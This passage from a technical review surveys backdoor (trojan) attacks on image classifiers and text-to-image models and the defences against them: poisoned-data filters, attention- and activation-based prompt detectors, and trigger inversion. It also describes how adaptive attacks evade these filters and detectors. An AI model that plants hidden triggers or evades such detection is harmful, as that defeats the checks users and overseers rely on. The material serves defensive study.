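| Small patch (BadNets) | 100.0% | 98.0% | 100.0% |
| Faint picture over the whole image (Blend) | 0.0% | 53.8% | 96.4% |
| Invisible, different for each image (ISSBA) | 0.0% | 63.5% | 100.0% |
| Depends on the image (Dynamic) | 30.6% | 87.8% | 99.8% |
| Patch, with correct labels on the poisoned images (CL) | 33.3% | 94.4% | 100.0% |
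| Works on one class only (TaCT) | 33.1% | 62.9% | 100.0% |
| Adaptive, faint picture (Adap-Blend) | 0.0% | 13.3% | 6.9% |
| Adaptive, patches (Adap-Patch) | 0.0% | 10.0% | 0.0% |

Activation clustering did badly even against attacks not designed to evade it. The figures are averages over three runs, so values close to a third probably mean it worked once and failed twice. SPECTRE handled all six existing attacks, which suggests that the groups did separate and that the older filters weren't good enough at detecting the gap.

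All of these filters failed against the adaptive attacks. These attacks make the network rely on a mixture of the trigger and the image's ordinary content, so the trigger no longer dominates the activations. After filtering with SPECTRE and retraining, the ASR was still 69.0% for Adap-Blend and 94.8% for Adap-Patch. Chen and colleagues had written in 2018 that an attacker who controls only the data had no obvious way around their defence.

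Evading detection made the attack less effective. Without any defence, Adap-Blend had an ASR of 76.5%, compared with 89.0% for the ordinary Blend attack. The adaptive attacks also became much easier to detect when Qi and colleagues raised the number of poisoned images to 1,000. When they used their knowledge of which images were poisoned to draw the best possible boundary between poisoned and clean images, some difference between the two groups remained, so a better filter might still find the poisoned ones.

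An earlier attack, described in *Hidden Trigger Backdoor Attacks* (2019), had already evaded spectral signatures in most tests. The poisoned class had 800 images, 100 of them poisoned. The filter was applied to that class alone and flagged 135 images, but for most pairs of classes it found none of the poisoned ones. Picking 135 images at random would have found about 17, so the poisoned images must have looked more typical of their class than many clean ones did.

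The share of poisoned images removed is also a poor predictor of whether the trojan survives retraining. In tests by Qi and colleagues, spectral signatures removed about 63% of the poisoned images for both ISSBA and TaCT, leaving about fifty in each case. After retraining, the ASR was 1.1% for ISSBA and 96.4% for TaCT.

Le, Le-Cong and colleagues (2025), in *Optimizing Spectral Signature in Code Backdoor Detection*, found the same weak relationship in models that process computer code. They also found that the usual settings for spectral signatures were not the best in two-thirds of their attack scenarios. In one case, the ASR after filtering was still 100% with the usual settings but 4.29% with better ones. Some reported failures may therefore come from poor settings. But no single configuration was best in every scenario, and a defender who doesn't know the attack can't measure the ASR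 to choose one.

*SoK* (Abad, Krček and colleagues, 2025) tested 16 defences against five attacks on several kinds of network. One of the defences, spectral signatures, often preserved accuracy on clean inputs but left the trojan working.

### A trigger can be an ordinary feature

Khaddaj, Leclerc and colleagues raise a more basic objection in *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks* (2023). They pasted hats onto some of the cat pictures in ImageNet, a large photograph collection, and left the labels correct. The trained network then tended to classify any picture with a hat as a cat. But cats in hats could also occur in an unpoisoned dataset, and nothing about the pictures or labels would show whether an attacker had added them.

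An attacker may not need to change the data. Khaddaj and colleagues could make an ordinary ImageNet classifier output "tennis ball" by adding a small tennis ball to a picture of something else. They also cite earlier work in which deer antlers had a similar effect on CIFAR-10 classifiers. A filter that removed every such pattern would remove much of what the network is supposed to learn.

This is why every detection method has to assume something about trojans. Khaddaj and colleagues sort existing defences by these assumptions. One is latent separability. Others are that the trigger is small, that poisoned examples don't help the network classify clean ones, and that the features needed for good accuracy appear in more examples than an attacker could poison.

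Some evidence suggests that this confusion occurs in practice. *Backdoor Vulnerabilities in Normally Trained Deep Learning Models* (2022) examines trojan-like weaknesses in networks that nobody had attacked. The silhouette scores from activation clustering did not distinguish sets containing images that exploited these weaknesses from clean sets. Tamang ran activation clustering five times on clean CIFAR-10 data. It flagged 1,731 of the 50,000 images in one run, 1,499 in another, and none in the other three. Tamang suggests that the network sometimes learns natural subgroups within a class, such as near-duplicate pictures, which k-means then separates.

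Khaddaj and colleagues propose a different assumption, that the trigger is the *strongest* feature in the data. They define the strength of a feature φ as

s_φ(k) = g_φ(k + 1) − g_φ(k)

where g_φ(k) is the network's average output for the given label, on examples with the feature, after training on exactly k other examples that have it. The strength is therefore the effect of adding one more. One more photograph of a rare dog breed helps the network recognise that breed, while one more photograph with some sky in it changes very little. The appeal of this assumption is that it depends on what makes an attack work. A trigger has to change the output a lot with few examples, and if some natural feature does so even more strongly, that feature would make a better trigger.

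They estimated the strengths by training 100,000 small networks on random subsets of CIFAR-10, then searched for groups of examples that strongly affected each other's outputs. They removed the highest-scoring 10% of the data (20% in one case) and retrained. In one test, mislabelled images with a trigger made up 1.5% of the data, and the undefended network classified only 19.9% of triggered images correctly. The figure was 19.7% with activation clustering, 31.0% with spectral signatures and 85.1% with the new method. Across all eight tests, the new method's figure was between 83% and 85%, and accuracy on clean images fell by 1.6 to 3.3 points. An existing filter, based on the assumption that poisoned examples don't help with clean ones, did slightly better in six of the eight.

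Even the new assumption failed in one test, where 5% of the data was poisoned. The networks had seen so many triggered images that one more made no difference, so the measured strength was close to zero. Training on smaller subsets solved the problem, but Khaddaj and colleagues could diagnose it because they knew which images were poisoned. Training 100,000 networks is also infeasible for large models.

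### Newer filters

One way to supply the missing assumption is to give the defender a few images known to be clean. This gives up an advantage that Chen and colleagues emphasised, since activation clustering needs no trusted data. Yang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *SCR*, use 30 trusted images per class. For each suspicious image, their method finds the weighted average of the trusted images' activations that comes closest to its own, and subtracts it:

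r_i = h_i − Σ_j α_ij h_j

Here h_i is the suspicious image's list of activations, the h_j are those of the trusted images with the same label, and the weights α_ij are nonnegative and add up to one. In the traffic-sign example, a real speed-limit sign leaves a remainder near (0, 0), while a stickered stop sign leaves about (−7, 9). A clean image can also leave a large remainder, because 30 images can't show everything a class may contain. The method therefore looks for a class in which many images shift in the same direction, by an unusually large amount compared with other classes.

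Yang and colleagues tested this method on three image datasets against up to twelve attacks, including Adap-Blend. On average, it found more than 99.5% of the poisoned images and wrongly flagged less than 2% of the clean ones. After removal and retraining, the average ASR was below 1%. These results are much better than those of the 2018 filters, but they don't fully answer Qi and colleagues, because Yang and colleagues included only attacks with an ASR above 80%, typically with 1% or 5% of the data poisoned. On CIFAR-10, 1% is 500 images. Qi and colleagues used 150, and their attacks became easier to detect as the number of poisoned images grew. The method also assumes a single target class, so if an attacker targeted many at once, perhaps none would stand out.

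Uneven datasets, in which some classes have many more examples than others, are another problem. *RPP* (2026) reports that attacks on these datasets need less poison, and that existing filters miss more of it and raise more false alarms. It proposes a filter with a mathematical guarantee that still works on such data.

Both 2018 methods start by collecting all the examples with one label. This is hard to do for text-to-image models, because their training pictures have captions instead of labels. A defender could group similar captions, but a group such as "pictures of dogs" varies far more than a class of speed-limit signs.

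Filters that compare each example with its nearest neighbours don't need labels. *Detecting Backdoor Samples in Contrastive Language Image Pretraining* (2025) tests several on the training data of CLIP, a model that learns to match pictures with captions. The first versions of Stable Diffusion use CLIP's text encoder. Two filters remained fairly stable with up to 5% of the data poisoned. Above that, poisoned examples start to have each other as neighbours and no longer look isolated, although comparing each example with more neighbours restored good detection at 10%. Another filter had an AUROC of 0 at 10%, which means it scored every poisoned example below every clean one. At lower levels, poisoned examples tended to score higher than clean ones, so a defender using that filter would need to know roughly how much of the data was poisoned to decide which end of the ranking to remove.

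## Do internal activations reveal a trojan in a text-to-image model?

Activation clustering needs the poisoned training set and a label for every example in it, and someone who downloads a text-to-image model usually has neither.

The idea behind activation clustering doesn't require the training data, though. If a trigger changes the network's internal behavior, anyone with white-box access can look for the change while the model is running. The detectors in this section use this change to score each prompt a user sends, and the defender blocks prompts with suspicious scores. The trojan remains in the model, so a trigger that the detector misses will still activate it.

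### Running a text classifier's detector on an image generator

In *Efficient Input-level Backdoor Defense on Text-to-Image Synthesis via Neuron Activation Variation*, Zhai, Li and colleagues (2025) tried BadActs on Stable Diffusion. BadActs flags inputs whose activations are unusual compared with those of clean inputs. It was designed for text classifiers, so the experiment tests direct transfer from those and not from image classifiers.

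The table gives the AUROC for four trojans. It also includes neuron coverage, a software-testing measure of the share of units whose output exceeds a threshold.

| Trojan | What the trigger changes | BadActs | Neuron coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| VillanDiffusion, one-word trigger | Whole picture | 97.4% | 62.0% |
| Rickrolling, whole-prompt version | Whole picture | 81.6% | 64.9% |
| EvilEdit | One object | 62.0% | 59.5% |
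| BadT2I, one-character trigger | A patch | 2.0% | 31.9% |

BadActs did well against the trojans that replace the whole picture, but not much better than guessing against EvilEdit. Its AUROC of 2.0% on BadT2I means that the activations did separate triggered prompts from clean ones, but in the wrong direction. Zhai and colleagues explain that BadT2I's triggered prompts produce more concentrated activations than clean prompts do, so an outlier detector rates them as more normal. Reversing the detector would fix the result for BadT2I but ruin it for VillanDiffusion, and a defender doesn't know which trojan the model has.

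Neuron coverage has the same problem, because some triggers raise it and others lower it. Its average AUROC over eight trojans was 54.5%. Triggers in an image generator have very different effects, so it makes sense that they shift the activations in different ways.

Lin and colleagues used known triggers to measure how strongly each unit responded at each denoising step, with and without the trigger, and plotted the difference. They first tested a BadDiffusion trojan in a model that generates small images without a prompt. A few units in the first three convolutional layers responded much more strongly to the triggered noise, mostly early in denoising. Similarly, Gu and colleagues found groups of units in the trojaned traffic-sign network that activated only for the trigger. In Stable Diffusion, with a trojan planted by personalisation, the units differed much less from one another, and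 the differences became clearer as denoising went on.

The two experiments used different attacks, recorded different kinds of layer and put the trigger in different places, so they don't establish that text-to-image models spread their trojans out more evenly. BadDiffusion's trigger is a pattern in the starting noise, which the first convolutional layers receive almost directly, so we would expect a strong response there. The personalisation trojan was also fairly weak, working only about half the time. Still, the plots suggest that a defender can't count on finding a handful of obvious trojan units in Stable Diffusion.

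### When the trigger takes over the attention maps

Cross-attention gives each word in the prompt a map of where it affects the picture. With a clean prompt about a man with glasses near a beach, for example, each word's map has its own shape. In 2024, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (a different group from the one behind EvilEdit) reported in *T2IShield* that some triggers make all these maps look alike, which they call the *assimilation phenomenon*. They attribute it to the trigger having to suppress the other words in order to produce the attacker's picture whatever the prompt.

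Their simpler detector lets the model generate the picture in 50 steps, averages each word's map over those steps, and then measures how much the maps differ:

F = (1/L) · Σ_i ‖M_i − M̄‖

L is the number of words or word pieces in the prompt, M_i is the averaged map for word i, and M̄ is the average of all the maps. The double bars mean squaring the differences at every location, adding them up and taking the square root. A low F means the maps are alike, which may indicate a trojan.

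Suppose a prompt has only the words "dog" and "grass", and each word's map has four locations. In a clean model, the weights might be 0.9, 0.9, 0.1 and 0.1 for the dog and 0.1, 0.1, 0.9 and 0.9 for the grass. The average of the two maps is 0.5 everywhere, each map is √(4 × 0.4²) = 0.8 from that average, and F is 0.8. If a trigger changed the weights to 0.5, 0.6, 0.4 and 0.5 for the dog and 0.5, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.5 for the grass, F would fall to about 0.14. For real maps, which are much larger, Wang and colleagues set the threshold at 2.5.

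F measures only how much the maps differ, not how they differ. A more elaborate detector in the same work therefore compresses each map to 20 numbers and computes their covariance matrix, which records how the numbers vary together across the words. It then takes the logarithm of the matrix, because a standard classifier that draws a straight boundary doesn't work well on raw covariance matrices. Finally, it applies such a classifier, trained on 3,000 clean prompts and 3,000 triggered ones. The defender therefore needs triggered prompts from trojans that somebody already understands.

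Wang and colleagues tested both detectors on Rickrolling and VillanDiffusion. They measured the F1 score, which combines the share of triggered prompts a detector catches with the share of its alarms that are correct.

| Detector | Rickrolling | VillanDiffusion |
|---|---|---|
| Difference between maps (F) | 95.0% | 78.0% |
| Covariance | 90.8% | 86.9% |

VillanDiffusion was harder to detect because its maps have similar shapes but different strengths, so they resemble clean maps more. The simple detector caught 95.8% of its triggered prompts, but only 66.1% of the prompts it flagged had triggers, in a test where half of all prompts did. The test used different triggers and targets from the training set, but they came from the same two attacks, both of which replace the whole picture.

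T2IShield also tries to find the trigger within a suspicious prompt. It splits the prompt in half, generates a picture from each half, and keeps the half whose picture looks like the one from the full prompt. It repeats this until one word or word piece remains, or treats the prompt as a false alarm if neither half gives a similar picture. With the best settings, the search had an F1 score of 86.4%. It depends on the trigger producing nearly the same picture without the rest of the prompt, so it suits the same kind of trojan as the detectors.

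### Why the maps look normal with EvilEdit

Lin and colleagues suggest that they saw no assimilation with EvilEdit because a precise target, such as replacing one object, has little effect on the other words. In their example, the prompt asks for a dog and the picture shows a cat. The map for "dog" covers the cat and the other words have their usual maps, so the shapes all look normal. To notice the trojan, a defender would have to check whether the map for "dog" covers a dog, and Lin and colleagues propose using the maps in this more detailed way.

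*Fine-grained Prompt Screening* (Xu, Zhong and colleagues, 2025) describes the same limitation. It distinguishes *universal* trojans, whose trigger overrides the whole prompt, from *class-specific* ones, whose trigger changes one kind of object. When EvilEdit turns a "beautiful cat" into a zebra, the zebra still walks among people if the prompt asked for that, so the maps look like those of a clean prompt.

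An experiment by Zhai and colleagues supports this explanation. They took 500 triggered prompts, masked an ordinary word in each, and measured how much the neuron coverage changed. It hardly changed with Rickrolling and VillanDiffusion, because the trigger was determining the picture, but it did change with BadT2I and EvilEdit, so the ordinary words were still affecting the picture. Many classifier defences are based on the assumption that a trigger determines the output whatever else is in the input, and T2IShield applies this assumption to image generators. The assumption is reasonable for classifiers, which give only one answer, but it fails for a trojan that changes only part of a picture.

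### Checking whether a word changes an object's meaning

Xu and colleagues built their detector, GrainPS, on the weaker assumption that the trigger changes how the model interprets at least one object in the prompt. This change appears in the keys and values, the vectors that cross-attention computes for each word. In a clean model, these vectors are very similar for "beautiful cat" and "cat", but in a model attacked with EvilEdit, the vectors for "beautiful cat" are roughly the same as those for "zebra".

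GrainPS first picks out the nouns in the prompt and then pairs every word with each of them. For each pair, it compares the keys and values of the two words together with those of the noun alone:

SA = S_attention(word + noun, noun) − S_language(word + noun, noun)

S_attention is the cosine similarity between the two sets of keys and values, averaged over all cross-attention layers. Cosine similarity is 1 for vectors that point in the same direction and 0 for unrelated ones. S_language is the same kind of similarity computed with BERT, a separate language model that the attacker hasn't touched. A low score may indicate a trojan.

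Subtracting BERT's similarity accounts for words that legitimately change a noun's meaning a great deal, as "hot" does to "dog". If the image generator and BERT both give a similarity of 0.5 between "hot dog" and "dog", the score is 0 and there is no alarm. If BERT gives 0.9 for "beautiful cat" and "cat" while the trojaned generator gives 0.4, the score is −0.5.

Xu and colleagues set the threshold at the average of the lowest 5% of scores from 1,000 clean captions. Some clean pairs will always fall below this threshold, so one low score isn't enough to raise an alarm. GrainPS counts the low scores for each word, with double weight if the word is next to the noun, and raises an alarm when the count is high. The word with the high count is the suspected trigger, so no separate search is necessary.

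GrainPS also saves computation by using only the text encoder and the matrices that produce the keys and values, without running the denoiser. But if a trojan leaves those parts unchanged, GrainPS will give exactly the same scores as it would for a clean model. Xu and colleagues report that it did better than T2IShield on universal and class-specific trojans. They tested it on four attacks (Rickrolling, VillanDiffusion, personalisation and EvilEdit), all of which change the whole picture or an object. It isn't obvious that a trigger for a corner patch would change the meaning of any noun.

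### Masking one word at a time

The detector that Zhai and colleagues propose, NaviT2I, makes no assumption about which part of the picture the trigger affects. It assumes only that removing the trigger changes the model's activations by an unusual amount. It works as follows:

1. Run the first denoising step with the full prompt and record the activations.
2. Replace one word with a blank, run the first step again from the same starting noise, and measure how much the activations change.
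3. Repeat this for every word except very common ones such as "the", which would fire too often to be useful triggers.
4. Compare the largest change with the typical one.

Masking an important word will naturally change the activations more than masking an unimportant one. NaviT2I therefore divides the change by how far the prompt's text vectors move:

V_k = δ(c, c_k) / D(c, c_k)

Here c is the prompt and c_k is the prompt with word k masked. The change in activations, δ, is the average absolute difference in each layer, added up over all the layers. D is the distance between the two sets of text vectors. The score for the whole prompt is

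S = max(V) / mean(V′)

where V is the list of values for all the words and V′ is what remains of the list after removing the top quarter or so.

Suppose the six words in a prompt have the values 0.9, 1.0, 1.0, 1.1, 1.2 and 5.2. Removing the two highest leaves an average of 1.0, and dividing the highest value by this average gives a score of 5.2. Without the last word, the score would be about 1.2. Because the division compares the words in a prompt with each other, making all activations more concentrated, as BadT2I does, no longer lets a trojan escape detection.

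Masking also improves detection with neuron coverage, the cruder measure. When Zhai and colleagues used the largest change in coverage from masking a word, instead of the coverage itself, the average AUROC rose from 54.5% to 71.1%. Measuring the change layer by layer, as NaviT2I does, raised it to 96.3%. The next table compares the AUROCs of NaviT2I and the two T2IShield detectors on Stable Diffusion v1.4.

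| Trojan | What the trigger changes | T2IShield, F | T2IShield, covariance | NaviT2I |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rickrolling, whole prompt | Whole picture | 95.4% | 94.1% | 99.9% |
| VillanDiffusion, one-word trigger | Whole picture | 84.8% | 92.6% | 98.9% |
| VillanDiffusion, longer trigger | Whole picture | 85.0% | 98.0% | 99.9% |
| Rickrolling, style | Style | 50.3% | 80.2% | 99.8% |
| BadT2I, one-character trigger | A patch | 51.2% | 62.1% | 97.0% |
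| BadT2I, sentence trigger | A patch | 48.7% | 70.7% | 89.7% |
| Personalisation | One object | 63.0% | 68.5% | 99.8% |
| EvilEdit | One object | 51.2% | 57.8% | 85.5% |

T2IShield works on the first three trojans, but its simpler version performs close to chance on most of the others. NaviT2I does better in every row. It does worst on EvilEdit, even though the test somewhat favoured the detector. EvilEdit and the personalisation attack often failed on ordinary captions, so Zhai and colleagues kept only the triggered captions that set off the trojan.

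The layers that best reveal the trojan also depend on the attack. For EvilEdit, which alters cross-attention, the AUROC was 87.2% with the attention layers alone and 82.6% with the convolutional layers alone. For BadT2I, the convolutional layers did better, at 97.9% against 94.8% for the attention layers. Using all the layers was a compromise that worked reasonably well for both attacks.

A detector with a high AUROC can still make many mistakes in use, because the defender has to choose a threshold. Zhai and colleagues set it 1.2 standard deviations above the average score of some clean prompts. If the scores follow a bell curve, about 11.5% of clean prompts will exceed the threshold and cause false alarms. With the whole-prompt version of Rickrolling, NaviT2I's accuracy was only 91.2% despite the AUROC of 99.9%. Raising the threshold to 1.5 standard deviations increased the accuracy to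 93.5%, so most of the mistakes must have been false alarms. But the same change reduced the accuracy on EvilEdit from 71.7% to 66.8%. A defender who doesn't know which trojan to expect can't choose the best threshold for it.

Zhai and colleagues also tried to evade their own detector by training a version of BadT2I with a penalty for changing the activations when the trigger is present. With a weak penalty, the trojan worked every time and the detector's AUROC was still at least 93.6%. A stronger penalty lowered the AUROC to 81.2%, but the trojan then fired on only 42% of prompts with the trigger, and on 13% of clean ones. With the strongest penalties, the model could no longer draw anything.

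They also considered triggers with no particular word to mask. When the trigger was a biblical writing style, the attack succeeded only 28.5% of the time, and they concluded that such trojans were hard to plant in diffusion models. The 2026 attack that uses a meaning as its trigger suggests that planting them has become easier. NaviT2I could do worse against that attack, because masking one word might leave the meaning in place.

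### Learning what a normal run looks like

T2IShield, GrainPS and NaviT2I each look for a particular sign of a trojan. Li and colleagues (2026) instead trained a small network to predict how a clean run of the image generator continues from one step to the next. Their detector, NDDL, flags a prompt when the prediction is badly wrong. NDDL needs only clean prompts, like NaviT2I but unlike T2IShield's covariance detector.

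At each step, NDDL records the cross-attention weights, the grid that will become the picture, and the noise that the denoiser predicts. These are too large to use directly, so NDDL summarises them in a shorter list of numbers, r_t. For the attention weights, the list includes how widely attention spreads over the words and how much each word receives. For the grid and the predicted noise, it includes their size, how much they have changed since the last step, and how much fine detail they contain.

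The prediction network takes r_t and the step number t and predicts the change to the next step. If G is that prediction, the error is

E_t = ‖r_{t+1} − (r_t + G(r_t, t))‖² / d

where d is the length of the list. NDDL averages the errors over short windows of five steps and uses the highest average as the prompt's score. Averaging over the whole run would hide a trojan that disturbs only a few steps, while a single step would be too noisy.

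Li and colleagues give a simple argument for why this should work. Suppose the network's predictions for normal behaviour are never off by more than a distance η, and the trigger adds a disturbance of size δ to a step. The error is then at most η for a clean prompt and at least δ − η for a triggered one. If δ is more than 2η, a threshold on the error can separate clean prompts from triggered ones perfectly. The assumption about η may fail, though, because a clean prompt that is very unlike the training prompts could also produce a large error and look like a triggered one.

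Li and colleagues compared the detectors on 1,000 clean and 1,000 triggered prompts for each of five attacks on Stable Diffusion v1.5. The table shows the share of prompts each detector classified correctly, so guessing would score 50%. STEBA is a 2026 attack designed to plant trojans more quickly. STEDF, a detector from the same work, looks for patterns in the weights and for uneven behaviour over time.

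| Attack | T2IShield | NaviT2I | STEDF | NDDL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadT2I | 84.8% | 96.3% | 99.3% | 99.0% |
| EvilEdit | 85.3% | 94.8% | 98.0% | 98.5% |
| MasqLoRA | 81.3% | 91.3% | 97.5% | 98.2% |
| Rickrolling | 85.5% | 88.0% | 96.2% | 98.2% |
| STEBA | 73.3% | 79.8% | 89.3% | 96.8% |

NDDL was the most accurate on every attack except BadT2I, where STEDF was slightly ahead. NDDL's advantage was largest on STEBA, where the other detectors did worst. NDDL can also locate the trigger within the prompt. It replaces each word in turn with several words that carry little meaning, such as "the" or "of", and checks whether the score drops. This identified every part of the trigger in 98.8% of cases for a one-token trigger and 89.2% for a whole sentence, compared with 96.8% and 81.5% for NaviT2I.

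These are very good results, but some of the other numbers in the table are hard to reconcile with earlier ones. T2IShield classified 84.8% of the BadT2I prompts correctly here, whereas Zhai and colleagues measured 50.0% and 53.4% for its two versions with the one-character trigger. On EvilEdit, it scored 85.3% here, against 49.3% and 50.8% in their tests. The version of Stable Diffusion doesn't explain the gap, because Zhai and colleagues repeated their tests on v1.5 and T2IShield still did about as badly. NaviT2I's accuracy on EvilEdit was also higher here, at 94.8%, than in its own designers' tests, at 71.7%.

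The prompts might explain some of the difference in results. Li and colleagues used prompts written by users of image generators, taken from the same collection used to develop T2IShield, while Zhai and colleagues used photo captions. T2IShield's covariance detector would also do better if someone retrained it on examples of the attack in question. Neither explanation accounts for why assimilation would be enough to catch 85% of EvilEdit's prompts, when Lin and colleagues and Xu and colleagues both failed to see it with that attack.

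The AUROCs that Li and colleagues report are also odd, because they are within about one percentage point of the accuracy for every detector and attack. Usually the AUROC is clearly higher, as in the tests by Zhai and colleagues, because it doesn't depend on choosing a good threshold. The two would be this close if Li and colleagues computed the AUROC from each detector's yes-or-no decisions instead of its scores, so it would be unwise to compare these AUROCs with those from other work. The ranking of the detectors is more believable than the exact percentages, since NaviT2I beats T2IShield in both sets of tests. But so far the evidence that NDDL beats NaviT2I comes from NDDL's designers.

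Li and colleagues also tested NDDL with parts removed, using BadT2I. Its accuracy was 63.5% with only the attention weights, 59.5% with only the grid, and 58.7% with only the predicted noise, which is not much better than guessing. The best pair, attention and grid, reached 89.8%, and all three together reached 99.0%. If this gain from combining sources holds up for other attacks, it would explain why detectors that use only one source tend to miss some trojans. The choice of sampler made little difference, with accuracy between 97.7% and 99.0% for the four that Li and colleagues tried.

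### Early steps or middle steps?

NaviT2I uses only the first denoising step, and its AUROC falls when it uses later ones. NDDL does best from step 16 to step 30 of 50, and worst in the first 15. The two detectors measure different things, so these results don't contradict each other.

The argument for the early steps is that this is when the prompt has the most influence. Near the end, the picture is almost complete, and the denoiser can tell what is noise by looking at the picture. Zhai and colleagues prove a version of this for an idealised model:

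‖ε_θ(x_t, t, c) − ε_θ(x_t, t, c′)‖ ≤ O((1/α) · exp(−1 / (2σ_t²)))

The left side is the difference between the noise predictions for two prompts, c and c′, from the same noisy picture. On the right, σ_t is the amount of noise left, O(…) means "up to a constant factor", and α is a lower limit on the probability of each training picture given either prompt. The exponential part shrinks quickly as the noise disappears, from 0.61 when σ_t is 1 to about 0.000004 when σ_t is 0.2.

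The proof assumes a perfectly trained model, a finite set of possible pictures, and a reasonably large α. A trigger that always produces one particular picture makes every other picture almost impossible, so α is close to zero and the bound allows large differences to persist for longer. The theorem therefore fits a clean model better than some trojaned ones.

However, a practical test supports the same conclusion. Zhai and colleagues switched prompts partway through a run, giving the model a triggered prompt for the early steps and a clean one for the rest, or the reverse. The final picture followed the early prompt, even when that prompt covered fewer steps. They showed this for one example each of BadT2I and Rickrolling.

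NaviT2I can use this because it compares two runs that start from identical noise and whose prompts differ by one word. At the first step, any difference in the activations must come from that word. At later steps, the images in the two runs also differ, and this affects the activations.

NDDL has only one run, and no copy of the prompt without the trigger to compare it with. It has to notice that the run itself is abnormal. Li and colleagues suggest that the trigger hasn't had enough effect for this in the early steps. They also show how the effect can grow. If e_t is the distance between a triggered run and the corresponding clean one at step t, then

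e_{t+1} ≤ L_t · e_t + δ_t

where δ_t is the disturbance that the trigger adds at that step and L_t limits how much the model can magnify an existing difference. Each step can add a new disturbance to what is left of the earlier ones. In the last steps, clean runs also start to vary a lot, which makes the abnormal ones harder to pick out. The middle is where the trigger has had time to act and clean runs are still predictable. The activation plots by Lin and colleagues fit this account, since the differences they saw in Stable Diffusion also became clearer as the denoising went on.

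Detection time depends on which steps a method uses. NaviT2I runs one step for the full prompt and one for each masked word, or about seven steps for a typical photo caption. Zhai and colleagues timed it at 1.2 seconds per prompt, compared with 7.4 seconds for T2IShield, which needs all 50 steps. NaviT2I can therefore reject a prompt before the model generates the picture. NDDL has to run the first 30 steps to reach the end of its best range, so the picture is more than half finished before it can flag the prompt. This adds little time if the user wanted the picture anyway. Finding the trigger takes much longer, because NDDL has to start a new run for every word and every substitute.

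## Can a hidden trigger be reconstructed from the network itself?

T2IShield, NaviT2I and the other detectors for text-to-image models can reveal a trojan only after somebody sends a prompt containing the trigger. Trigger inversion tries to find the trigger in advance, using only the network and perhaps some clean inputs. A defender who succeeds knows what the trojan does and can try to remove it before anyone activates it.

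### Searching one label at a time

*Neural Cleanse* (Wang et al., 2019) introduced the classic method for image classifiers, which is based on the idea that a trojan creates a shortcut to the attacker's label. To make a clean network label every traffic sign "speed limit", a defender would have to alter a large part of each picture, but if the network has a trojan triggered by a small yellow square, adding that square is enough. The smallest change that sends every picture to the attacker's label can therefore be no larger than the trigger, and it should be much smaller than the change that any other label requires.

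Neural Cleanse represents a possible trigger as a pattern Δ, which holds the colours, and a mask m, which sets how strongly to apply the pattern at each pixel:

x′ = (1 − m) · x + m · Δ

Here x is a clean picture and x′ is the same picture with the candidate trigger. Where m is 0 the pixel stays as it was, and where m is 1 the pattern replaces it. Values in between let the search adjust the mask gradually. For each label y, the search then looks for the mask and pattern that minimise

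ℓ(y, f(x′)) + λ · |m|

over a set of clean pictures. f(x′) is the network's output, and ℓ is the classification error, which is small when the network gives x′ the label y. |m| is the sum of the mask values, or roughly the number of pixels replaced. The weight λ balances the two aims, and the program adjusts it during the search so that more than 99% of the pictures still end up with label y.

After repeating this for every label, the defender has one mask size per label and looks for one that is abnormally small:

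anomaly index = |size − median| / (1.4826 × MAD)

MAD is the *median absolute deviation*, the median distance between the sizes and their median. If the sizes follow a bell curve, multiplying the MAD by 1.4826 makes it comparable to a standard deviation. Neural Cleanse flags any label whose index is above 2 and whose mask is smaller than the median.

Suppose a network has ten labels with mask sizes of 58, 60, 61, 62, 64, 65, 66, 68, 70 and 12. The median is 63. The distances from it are 5, 3, 2, 1, 1, 2, 3, 5, 7 and 51, and their median is 3. The last label's index is 51 / (1.4826 × 3), or about 11.5, so that label is very probably the attacker's target. The next highest index is about 1.6, for the mask of size 70. Medians work better here than the mean and standard deviation because the small mask inflates the standard deviation so much that the mask would lie less than three standard deviations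 from the mean.

Wang and colleagues tested the method on six trojaned classifiers of digits, traffic signs and faces, with between 10 and 2,622 labels. All six had an index above 3, and all the clean versions had one below 2. In two of the face recognisers, the method also flagged labels that the trojan did not target, 23 in one and one in the other. The search took 5.2 hours on a network with 1,283 labels, or 14.6 seconds per label. On the largest networks it took up to 17 days. Stopping each search early, then finishing it only for the most suspicious labels and a random sample for comparison, cut the 5.2 hours to 1.3.

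The search finds an input that works like the trigger but may not be the trigger itself. When the trigger was a small white square, the reconstruction appeared in the right place but had a few pixels missing or in the wrong colour. Two of the face recognisers had been trojaned by a different attack, which designs its trigger to excite particular units in the network. For these, the reconstructed masks were about a sixth and an eleventh the size of the real triggers and in another part of the picture, but they still worked more than 97.5% of the time.

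An inexact trigger can be useful if it activates the same units as the real one. Wang and colleagues built a filter that rejects pictures that strongly activate those units. When set to reject 5% of clean pictures, the filter missed at most 1.63% of the triggered ones in the four networks whose triggers were white squares. In the other two networks, it missed 4.3% and 28.5%.

### Triggers that the search misses

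Neural Cleanse depends on the trigger being small. When Wang and colleagues enlarged the white square on traffic signs beyond 14 by 14 pixels, about a fifth of the picture, the mask reconstructed for the target label no longer stood out from those for the other labels. The limit was 39% of the picture for a face recogniser with 1,283 labels but only 18% for the digit classifier, where smaller changes to an image were enough to reach the clean labels.

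The comparison also assumes that most labels are clean. On the traffic-sign network, it became unreliable once more than 8 of the 43 labels had their own trojan. The search reconstructed every trigger, but so many masks were small that none looked unusual. A defender could still spot the problem by looking at the reconstructed patterns.

Some trojans work only on pictures from one class. Finding these requires a separate search for each pair of original and target labels, so 43 traffic signs need 1,806 searches instead of 43. Wang and colleagues showed that this approach could work on digits.

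The mask is another limitation. Wang, Mei and colleagues (2022) point out in *Rethinking the Reverse-engineering of Trojan Triggers* that earlier inversion methods look for a fixed pattern and fail to detect triggers such as a change of image style. A sepia tint, for example, changes each pixel by an amount that depends on its original colour, so no single small patch can imitate it.

### Training a classifier to recognise trojaned networks

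A defender can also judge a whole network without looking for its trigger. One way is to collect many clean and trojaned networks and train a second classifier to tell them apart. *Universal Litmus Patterns* (Kolouri, Saha and colleagues, 2020) feeds every network the same special patterns to get a description that the classifier can use as input. Other detectors look for statistical anomalies in the weights without running the network.

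The TrojAI programme compared weight analysis with trigger inversion over several years. It began in 2020 with detection and expanded in 2022 to removal and more kinds of AI. Research teams submitted detectors, and the organisers ran them on networks the teams had not seen. According to the final report by Reese and colleagues, weight analysis was fast and worked best on small networks when the defender had a reference set to compare with. In large, complex networks, the trojan's effect on the weights was too small to stand out. Trigger inversion required much more computation but was "arguably the most successful approach", especially as the networks grew in later rounds.

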